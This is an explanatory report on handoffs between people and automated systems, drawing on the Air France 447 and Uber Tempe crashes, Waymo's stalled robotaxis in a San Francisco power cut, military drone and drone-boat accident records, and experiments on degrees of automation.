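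The true share of very slow responses could be even higher, because reported averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. But simulators may exaggerate the ordinary delay. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, though the averages for the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

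Many experiments give distracted drivers a fixed budget of seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone, because a short one leaves slow drivers too little time and a very long one can make the request seem like a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budget exceeded the usual takeover time by about six seconds on average. But their proposal depends on that prediction, and they describe cameras that track the driver's gaze and sensors that monitor her mental state as still emerging technologies.

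When a system forces a handoff, much of the person's work is diagnosing the problem, according to Grindley, Phillips and colleagues in *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025). They interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, who each described one intervention they chose to make and one the system initiated. When the system initiated the intervention, a larger share of the pilots' comments concerned working out the cause while the problem was still unfolding. Four of the nine system-initiated cases involved failed air data sensors, which measure quantities such as airspeed. Nine pilots are too few to measure how often the need for diagnosis causes trouble, and the study excluded crashes.

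### Air France 447

A similar sensor failure began the handoff on Air France Flight 447. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the flight computers received inconsistent readings, and the autopilot disconnected.

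At the same time, the aircraft changed its control law, which is the set of rules its computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under the A330's normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft stalls. The alternate law that replaced it had no such protection, and it took effect just as the pilots had to take over manual control.

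The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning returned. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the handoff began.

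The computers completed the first two steps of this handoff by detecting the bad readings and alerting the crew at once, but the crew failed at the third. According to the BEA, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings, and they never recognized the stall. The co-pilots had not trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which matches Bainbridge's warning about unpracticed skills.

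The BEA also examined 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising, and none ended in a crash. The same kind of handoff could therefore lead to a brief disturbance or the loss of the aircraft, depending largely on what the crew did. Someone who knew only that the autopilot had disconnected would have been right to expect a safe outcome, but could not have ruled out a crash.

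### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

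| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and the software does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software finds her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is fully in the path, steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
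| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins a gradual slowdown and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to step in if necessary. But the alert sounded only after the delay, when the car, moving at about 40 miles per hour, had covered some 18 meters and had less than 4 meters left. The remaining 0.2 seconds was far less than the shortest average takeover time in the research by Zhang and colleagues.

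Uber's design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger without an alert. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked back at the road about a second before impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

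The crash is good evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem but weaker evidence for giving software more autonomy. Letting the software brake immediately in an emergency, as Uber later did, might have reduced the force of the impact. But the same software had failed for more than four seconds to recognize where a pedestrian was going, and in a car without an operator, no one could have corrected it.

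### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board. When a car is unsure what to do, it can contact a remote assistance agent, a person who answers questions but does not normally drive the car. If the car only needs consent, the exchange is, strictly speaking, an approval gate rather than a handoff.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller.

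Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

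City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

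Such a backlog can build up quickly. In an invented example, 70 human agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 requests a minute. At a steady 100 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait more than four minutes. The delay at one intersection then depends on what hundreds of other cars are doing, which months of watching a single car in normal conditions would not reveal. Fortune (2025) quotes the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' own software had failed.

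Waymo responded by giving the cars more autonomy in this situation. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and the cars use that information to cross dark intersections with fewer requests for remote assistance. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

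Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the claim that waiting for people can make a system less predictable, but the evidence concerns delays, not collisions. Waymo has not published how often a remote agent told a car to stay put when it would otherwise have entered a dangerous intersection, so the number of crashes the confirmations prevented is unknown. The remedy also covers only one kind of emergency. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

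### Planned handoffs and safe fallbacks

An operator who takes over at the end of a colleague's shift knows when the handoff will happen and can prepare for it. The process is usually running normally, and the colleague can stay if the operator is late. When a failure forces the handoff, the person most needs to respond quickly and correctly when the situation is hardest to understand. In the driving experiments, people took over faster when they could anticipate the request. Planning doesn't remove every risk, and accidents have also occurred during handoffs between drone control stations.

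The result also depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when the person doesn't respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she argued for a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be too severe, she argued against building the process. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but Flight 447's airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, so a system that held its attitude and engine power steady for that long might have been an adequate fallback. Instead, the crew had to do this themselves.

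Stopping is often safe for a single car on a quiet street. It was less safe in San Francisco because many robotaxis stopped on the same evening, on roads that ambulances and fire engines needed. Some also blocked other robotaxis. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote assistance may struggle with such gridlock if it treats each car as independent, because staff may have to free certain cars first. Engineers therefore can't judge a fallback by how one car behaves on its own.

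If the agent has a safe fallback, a person's late response mainly makes the finishing time harder to predict, but otherwise it makes the damage harder to predict as well. A coding agent stopped at a permission prompt usually has a safe fallback, since the unfinished repair can wait until the programmer returns. If the agent has stopped halfway through moving a live database, waiting may itself do harm.

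### Handoffs that work

Most handoffs go unnoticed because nothing goes wrong. Airline pilots routinely switch off the autopilot at a moment they choose, with the runway in view, and land by hand. Waymo's remote assistance also works without major disruption on most days. Waymo (2026) reported in *Advice, not control* that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only if the cars seldom need help at the same time.

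These figures show that a system can combine long stretches of autonomy with occasional human help at scale, but they don't include a success rate. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Remote staff can also give prompt but wrong answers. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

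## Accident records of uncrewed aircraft and boats

Military drones depended on remote operators long before robotaxis did, and US records of their accidents go back to the 1980s. Pilots land some of these aircraft by hand, while others fly whole missions from a stored plan, so the records allow a rough comparison of accidents at different levels of autonomy. However, accident counts measure harm, which is only a proxy for unpredictability, so they leave out a drone that strays from its route but lands safely.

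### Five drones and how people flew them

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reviews accidents involving the five main types of drone in US military service at the time. Williams counted human factors as a cause if the flight crew made a mistake or if poor displays, alarms or procedures contributed. An accident could have more than one cause.

| Aircraft | Takeoff and landing | Control during flight | Accidents | Accidents involving human factors |
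|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand, by a pilot standing near the runway | A pilot in a ground station sets altitude, heading and speed with knobs | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Pioneer | By hand, by a pilot who watches the aircraft, or from a launcher | Preprogrammed route, knobs or joystick | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Shadow | Launcher for takeoff, automatic system for landing | A pilot sets altitude, heading and speed through computer menus | 24 | 5 (21%) |
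| Predator | By hand, by a pilot who sees through a camera on the aircraft | Joystick and pedals, with an autopilot | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk | Preprogrammed | Preprogrammed, while a crew monitors | 3 | 1 (33%) |

A pilot landing a Hunter or a Pioneer uses a control box like the ones model-airplane hobbyists use. Pushing the stick left sends the aircraft to the pilot's left when it is flying away from him, but to his right when it is flying toward him. The aircraft's heading therefore works like a mode, although the pilot can see it. Landing errors caused or contributed to 7 of the Hunter's 32 accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 239. Takeoff errors played a part in another 3 Hunter accidents and 7 Pioneer accidents.

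The Shadow has no pilot beside the runway, and only five of its accidents involved human factors, but its automatic landing system failed in six. Those six make up 25% of the Shadow's accidents, while landing errors make up 22% of the Hunter's and 19% of the Pioneer's. Automation replaced one kind of landing accident with another, and landing's share of all accidents stayed about the same.

We can't tell from these shares whether landings became safer, because Williams did not have the number of landings. Suppose one drone has 20 accidents in 1,000 flights, five of them during landing, and another has four accidents in 1,000 flights, one of them during landing. Landing accounts for 25% of the accidents in both cases, but the first drone has five times as many landing accidents.

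The Predator had the highest share of accidents involving human factors, and it was also the drone that pilots flew most like an ordinary aircraft. Flying by hand does not seem to explain most of these accidents, since only one of the eight involved a landing error, while six involved mistakes in following procedures. The design of the ground station made such mistakes easier to make. In one case, a pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory during flight. Pilots also reported that the key sequence for controlling the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting off the engine.

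The Predator's autopilot also caused problems, according to an analysis by Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force major, that Williams cites. Its design made it easy for the pilot to be confused about which mode the aircraft was in. The pilot's main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the aircraft did not respond to the joystick, and the pilot needed about seven seconds to go through the four menus that turned it off.

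The percentages also depend on who classifies the accidents. According to Aviation Today (2005), a Defense Department study attributed 17% of drone accidents to human error, while other studies put the share at 34% to 51%. An Air Force study of 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 60%. The results differ between studies almost as much as they do between Williams's five aircraft. Williams's sources were also uneven. Many of the Pioneer accidents came with only a brief description, and for the Predator and Global Hawk he had only Class A mishaps, the most serious class in US military records. A mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs more than a set amount ($1 million in 2004).

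An aircraft's share of accidents involving human factors may also be low only because the aircraft broke down often. Mechanical or electrical failures contributed to 156 of the Pioneer's accidents. If engineers had eliminated most of those failures, the share involving human factors would have risen sharply, even with no change in how the pilots flew.

### Accidents during transfers of control

Drone crews can change during a flight in ways that airline crews can't. One ground station may pass the aircraft to another because radio range is limited, and a new crew may take over without having been present earlier in the flight. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) found problems with transfers of control in almost every drone system.

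On an ordinary Hunter flight, a pilot beside the runway handed the aircraft to a pilot in a ground station after takeoff and took it back before landing. Before one flight, a maintenance worker turned off the autopilot and forgot to turn it on again. The first pilot didn't need the autopilot for takeoff, so he had no reason to notice. The second pilot expected it to be working, and no display showed that it was off. He did not see that the aircraft was descending and could not recover it before it crashed. In another Hunter accident, a pilot took over from a colleague during training without completing the checks on his control box, and missed a switch that was in the wrong position.

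One Shadow crashed because it received a command that its operators had meant for a different aircraft. The automatic landing system had failed on that other Shadow, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's damaged antenna could not receive the command, so the ground station's software kept the command pending. The same station then took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land. The pending command stopped the second aircraft's engine, and it crashed too. The crew had not completed the checklist for taking control, and the station did not clearly show that the command was still active.

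A Predator crew carried out a checklist in the wrong order during a transfer of control between two ground stations, and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. The aircraft immediately dived and crashed.

A similar transfer ended better in July 2004, during a test of the Altair, a relative of the Predator. One of its two pilot consoles failed, and the crew switched to the other. The engine stopped as the second console came online, apparently because a fuel switch on that console was in the wrong position. The aircraft was high enough for the pilot to restart the engine using a checklist.

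Williams concluded that in most of these cases the people taking control did not know how the system was set. Even a small chance of a wrong setting adds up over many controls. If the receiving station has 10 switches, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being in the wrong position, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% per handoff. A checklist that catches nine out of ten wrong settings reduces this to about 0.1%, but only if the crew uses it.

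Williams suggested linking the two stations so that the receiver's settings automatically match the sender's, which would make handoffs depend less on the crew's memory. This would probably have prevented the Altair's engine from stopping. It would not have helped the Hunter whose autopilot was off, because the fault was in the aircraft and neither pilot knew about it. The second Shadow needed a different protection, such as software that ties each command to one aircraft.

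These accidents support the premise that handoffs add states that people misjudge. Williams describes only four among the 68 Hunter, Shadow and Predator accidents, though his sources often gave too little detail to rule out others. We can't calculate the risk per handoff without knowing how many went well.

These accidents are also harder to blame on restricted autonomy. Automatic takeoff and landing would have removed the Hunter's handoffs between the runway and the ground station. But the Predator and Altair were being operated by a crew on the ground when control moved to another station or console. A more autonomous drone might still need such a change when it flies out of range or a console fails. These systems most needed a reliable way to tell the next operator what state the aircraft was in.

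### Failures of preprogrammed flight

The Global Hawk was the most automated of the five drones. Planners prepared nearly everything before the flight, including taxiing, takeoff and landing, and took three to five weeks to write and check a plan. During the flight, the crew mainly monitored the aircraft and operated its sensors.

On one mission, a Global Hawk had a problem with the temperature of its electronics and landed at an alternate airport, as its plan provided. Its planning software had a rule for descents that set the speed between two successive points on the route to 155 knots if their altitudes differed enough. The developers had not considered that two points on the ground might differ that much in altitude. When the aircraft received the command to taxi, it accelerated toward 155 knots, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. The nose gear collapsed.

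The aircraft began to taxi only after a command, so this accident occurred despite a step much like an approval gate. The crew did not know the planned speed. Williams argued that the system should show this speed to anyone who orders the aircraft to taxi. An approval gate of this sort can prevent an accident only if it gives the person the relevant facts.

The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, crashed in a similar way on 4 November 2000. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter read 2 feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet. After a command to land, it descended 2 feet. The control system treated this as a completed landing and shut down the engine at 498 feet.

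In both cases, as Williams observed, the automation worked as its designers intended but did something they had not anticipated. Both aircraft would probably have done the same thing again in the same circumstances. An engineer who knew the planning rule and the taxi route could have predicted the speed of 155 knots exactly, but the crew had no reason to expect it. A long stretch of autonomy can therefore make an aircraft highly consistent without making it predictable to its operators.

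The loss of Helios, an experimental high-altitude drone, is harder to assign to one side. In June 2003, it broke apart after flying into strong turbulence. Its pilot could give instructions to the autopilot but could not directly control the aircraft's attitude, and he could not tell from his panel that it was about to go out of control. With better controls, he might have had some chance of saving it. But according to the accident report, he was becoming overloaded in the last 10 minutes, partly because of the handover procedure.

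Preplanning also means that people make some of their errors earlier, while planning. A Global Hawk crashed into the sea in June 2018 after an oil leak caused its engine to fail. Brian Everstine reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2020 that the crews had not properly planned where it could land in an emergency. A better plan might have given the aircraft a runway within reach.

### Accident rates per flying hour

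Accident rates per flying hour allow a fairer comparison than accident counts. The table lists the Air Force's lifetime rates of Class A mishaps for three drones: the MQ-1, the original Predator; the MQ-9 Reaper, its larger successor, which pilots also fly with a joystick; and the RQ-4 Global Hawk.

| Aircraft | Class A mishaps | Approximate flying hours | Rate per 100,000 hours | 95% interval for the rate |
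|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 | 134 | 2,080,000 | 6.45 | 5.4–7.6 |
| MQ-9, to 2021 | 62 | 2,670,000 | 2.32 | 1.8–3.0 |
| RQ-4, to 2021 | 9 | 311,000 | 2.89 | 1.3–5.5 |

Dividing the number of mishaps by the rate gives the hours. For example, nine mishaps at 2.89 per 100,000 hours means about 311,000 hours. The intervals show how much each rate could vary by chance. They are based on the assumption that mishaps occur independently and at a constant average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average, so a fleet that averages nine mishaps will often have six or twelve.

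For the Global Hawk, the lower limit is an average of 4.1 mishaps, which would produce nine or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is an average of 17.1, which would produce nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Over about 311,000 flying hours, these averages equal rates of 1.3 and 5.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours.

The Global Hawk's interval contains the MQ-9's entire interval. Two rates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so a direct comparison is better. At the MQ-9's rate, the Global Hawk would be expected to have 7.2 mishaps in its flying hours, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 30% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the Global Hawk's rate to the MQ-9's runs from 0.6 to 2.5. The highly automated Global Hawk could therefore be substantially safer than the MQ-9 or more than twice as dangerous.

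The difference between the two hand-flown aircraft is much more certain. The MQ-1's rate is 2.8 times the MQ-9's, and their intervals are far apart. Pilots controlled both in much the same way, so something other than the level of autonomy must explain most of the gap.

A mishap rate measures one kind of unpredictability. For an observer who knows only the type of aircraft, the probability p that a 20-hour flight will end in a Class A mishap is about 0.13% for the MQ-1 and 0.05% for the MQ-9. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is almost the same as p for such a rare event, so the MQ-1 was less predictable by this measure. But the measure leaves out everything else an operator might want to forecast, such as whether the aircraft will follow its route, respond to a command or land on time.

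### Other differences between the fleets

The Class A category can make an expensive aircraft look less safe because it uses a dollar threshold for damage. Williams lists prices of $20 million for a Global Hawk, $6 million for an MQ-9 and $2.4 million for an MQ-1. A hard landing that does damage worth 10% of the price would cost $2 million for the Global Hawk, $600,000 for the MQ-9 and $240,000 for the MQ-1. Under the $1 million threshold, only the Global Hawk's landing would be a Class A mishap. The threshold later rose to $2 million, so lifetime rates mix two standards. An accident with $1.5 million in damage would have counted in 2004 but not 15 years later.

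A higher price can also have the opposite effect, because the extra money buys better parts and backup systems. Williams noted that manufacturers of cheap drones saved money with wooden propellers and less watertight sealing, which left the aircraft more vulnerable to rain. Ice also affects small drones more. A tenth of an inch of ice on a Pioneer's wings is equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747's.

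New fleets tend to have more accidents than mature ones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an Air Force safety engineer attributed falling accident rates to the redesign of aircraft and systems. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* also credits operators' growing experience. The MQ-9 had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, a rate of 1.4 per 100,000 flight hours, well below its lifetime rate. The Global Hawk took more than two decades to fly about that many hours, so accidents from its early years strongly affect its lifetime rate. One Global Hawk crashed in December 2001, while the aircraft was still in flight testing, after a control malfunction during landing, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 30, 2001*. One mishap more or fewer would change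 the Global Hawk's lifetime rate by 0.32.

The aircraft also fly different missions. The Global Hawk can stay in the air for 32 hours and the Predator for a little over 24. If every flight lasted about that long, 100,000 flying hours would include about 3,100 Global Hawk landings and 4,200 Predator landings. With the same risk per landing, the Predator would have a third more landing accidents per flying hour. Counting accidents per landing would remove this difference, but it would be a poor measure for engine failures, which can happen at any time during a flight.

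Many Class A mishaps have little to do with how people and automation divide the work. On 16 December 2024, an MQ-9 Reaper lost thrust over the Mediterranean because a coupling failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), a report by Military.com, notes that a ring in the coupling had a history of wearing out. A more attentive pilot or a more capable autopilot could not have restored the thrust. Task & Purpose counted 12 Reapers lost in accidents outside combat since 2021, some because of mechanical failures and others because of pilots' mistakes. A useful test of autonomy would have to separate these causes.

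More recent figures don't provide such a test. Across all Air Force drones, the rate was 2.91 in fiscal 2023, the highest since 3.58 in fiscal 2016, according to Air Force Times (2024). The rate for crewed aircraft was 1.18. Military.com reports three Class A drone mishaps in 2018, six in each of the next three years, and then four, nine and seven, which it describes as an overall increase. If flying hours stayed roughly level, a constant risk could easily have produced all seven counts. They average 5.9 a year, and a Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 2.4.

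The best natural experiment would compare a single type of aircraft before and after it gained automatic landing, as the MQ-9 has, but even then the effect could be hard to see. Suppose a fleet has six Class A mishaps a year, and a fifth of them come from pilots' landing errors, roughly the share for the Hunter and Pioneer. An automatic system that prevented all these errors and never failed itself would prevent 1.2 mishaps a year. To distinguish this improvement reliably from chance, the Air Force would need nearly 30 years of records from before the change and as many from after it. Counting hard landings, including those that do little damage, would show any effect much sooner.

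### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had too few accidents with drone boats in the summer of 2025 to calculate an accident rate, but one shows in detail how a restriction on autonomy can fail. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. The drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether a person or a technical fault was responsible.

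Katrina Manson gives a fuller explanation in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). For safety, the crews kept the drones' autonomy mode off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on this mode. Once the mode was on, the software required the drone to stay 80 meters from all other objects, but the drone was still tied to the support boat. It sped up and slowed down, crossed back and forth in front of the boat and capsized it. It then turned toward the captain in the water, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain put his own boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. The episode lasted about three minutes.

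Jeans reported on the accident for Reuters in August 2025. A person with direct knowledge of it told him that it stemmed from both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software. The operator's mistake may therefore be only part of the explanation.

The captain expected to tow the drone boat with its engine in neutral, but a message from the dock took it out of neutral. The captain had no way to take control of the drone or stop it. Both the drone's hidden change of mode and the operator's error fit the argument that restrictions can add uncertainty.

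Yet giving the drone more autonomy in the harbor would not have helped. A boat that must stay 80 meters from every object can't behave sensibly in a crowded marina or while another boat is towing it. The lock was a reasonable restriction, but it was too easy to remove by accident. After the investigation, the drone boats received a physical button to block accidental commands, which made the restriction more reliable, and a prominent display to show people nearby which mode the boat was in.

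During another Navy test off California in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the first one's side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the second boat approached at high speed while the first was adrift. Jeans's source blamed a similar combination of software failures and human error, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Unless they disclose who or what was steering the second boat and whether anyone could have stopped it, the collision can't be counted as evidence for or against greater autonomy.

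## Partial and fuller automation compared in experiments and on the road

Accident records mix the effect of autonomy with differences between aircraft, missions and budgets. In an experiment, researchers can give people the same task and the same failure but different amounts of automation. They can then test more directly a stronger form of the claim, that partial automation is worse than either full automation or none. The reasoning is that a person who does the whole job stays alert, and a machine that does the whole job never hands it over, but when they share the job, the machine relies on a person who isn't paying attention.

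Most of these experiments vary the degree of automation, which is how much of a task a machine performs. Researchers usually divide a task into four stages, from gathering information to acting. In a hospital, a machine could draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, choose a treatment, or deliver the treatment through an infusion pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. It differs from autonomy, which is how much the machine does between one point of human involvement and the next. A pump that a nurse watches every second performs much of the task but has little autonomy.

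### The trade-off between routine work and failures

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation improves the joint performance of people and machines while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

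| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures are averages of Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Within one experiment, tau is 1 if every step up in automation improved performance and −1 if every step made it worse. The meta-analysis used rankings because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The figures therefore measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. The workload result was of borderline statistical significance.

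The losses were most consistent where automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's view that people lose awareness when they passively receive answers. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for an exact threshold. If the threshold is real, an approval gate usually falls on the worse side of it, because the machine chooses the action and the person only approves it.

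Under this trade-off, a moderately automated system should do better than manual work in routine conditions and better than a highly automated system after a failure, so an intermediate level isn't the worst choice. The result also counts against Endsley and Kiris's earlier suggestion that an intermediate level gives the best of both manual work and high automation.

### Experiments with intermediate levels

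Endsley and Kaber had earlier tested a range of intermediate levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people performed a simulated control task with four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The experimenters varied which functions the person and the computer performed, and made the automation fail several times. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

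One of their findings does fit the idea that intermediate levels of automation are worst. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. But this penalty applied only to generating options. When the computer selected the option, participants had a lower workload and better situation awareness, and performance improved slightly. The effect of sharing a job with a computer seems to depend on which part of the job is shared.

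*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared partial automation with full automation and manual control. In the partial condition, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and they made smaller tracking errors than under manual control.

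Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 students to keep aircraft apart in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation itself moved one of the aircraft. The automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster.

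### When the middle would be least predictable

The equal failure rate in that experiment makes the comparison fair, but it also removes what may be the main advantage of fuller automation. Engineers normally let a machine work alone for longer only when it fails less often. The variance formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the automation fails with probability q, and average performance is g points lower when it does. For an observer who doesn't know whether it will fail, the possibility of failure adds this much variance to the performance score:

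q(1 − q)g²

Suppose that a partly automated system fails on 5% of tasks and loses 20 points each time. These failures add a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 20², or 19. A more automated system loses 40 points when it fails, because its supervisor is less prepared. If it also fails on 5% of tasks, the added variance is 76, making it much less predictable than the first system. If it fails on only 0.5% of tasks, the added variance is about 8. Manual work has no automation to fail, so it adds no variance of this kind, although people's performance varies for other reasons.

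Partial automation can therefore be the least predictable level even if the lumberjack effect is real. This happens when fuller automation reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than it increases the square of the loss. If the loss doubles, the failure rate has to fall below about a quarter of its level under partial automation. An experiment that holds the failure rate constant can measure g at each level, but it can't show whether real systems meet this condition.

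### A challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results would apply to professionals in a complex plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalyzed four studies from nuclear plant simulators. In one, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers found 17 moments when a crew had probably fallen out of the loop, but concluded after an expert review that the expected losses of performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures.

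Their most direct test appeared in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator with a computerized procedure system, which helps operators carry out test procedures step by step. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from manual procedures to the most automated version.

In the scenarios, as Skraaning and Jamieson later described them, a crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The operators could stop the flow by closing a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak, then activated the relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut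 down automatically, which exposed the same fault once more. The faulty valve and the disturbance differed among the four versions, which the experimenters randomly assigned to the degrees of automation.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well the crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and this trend accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

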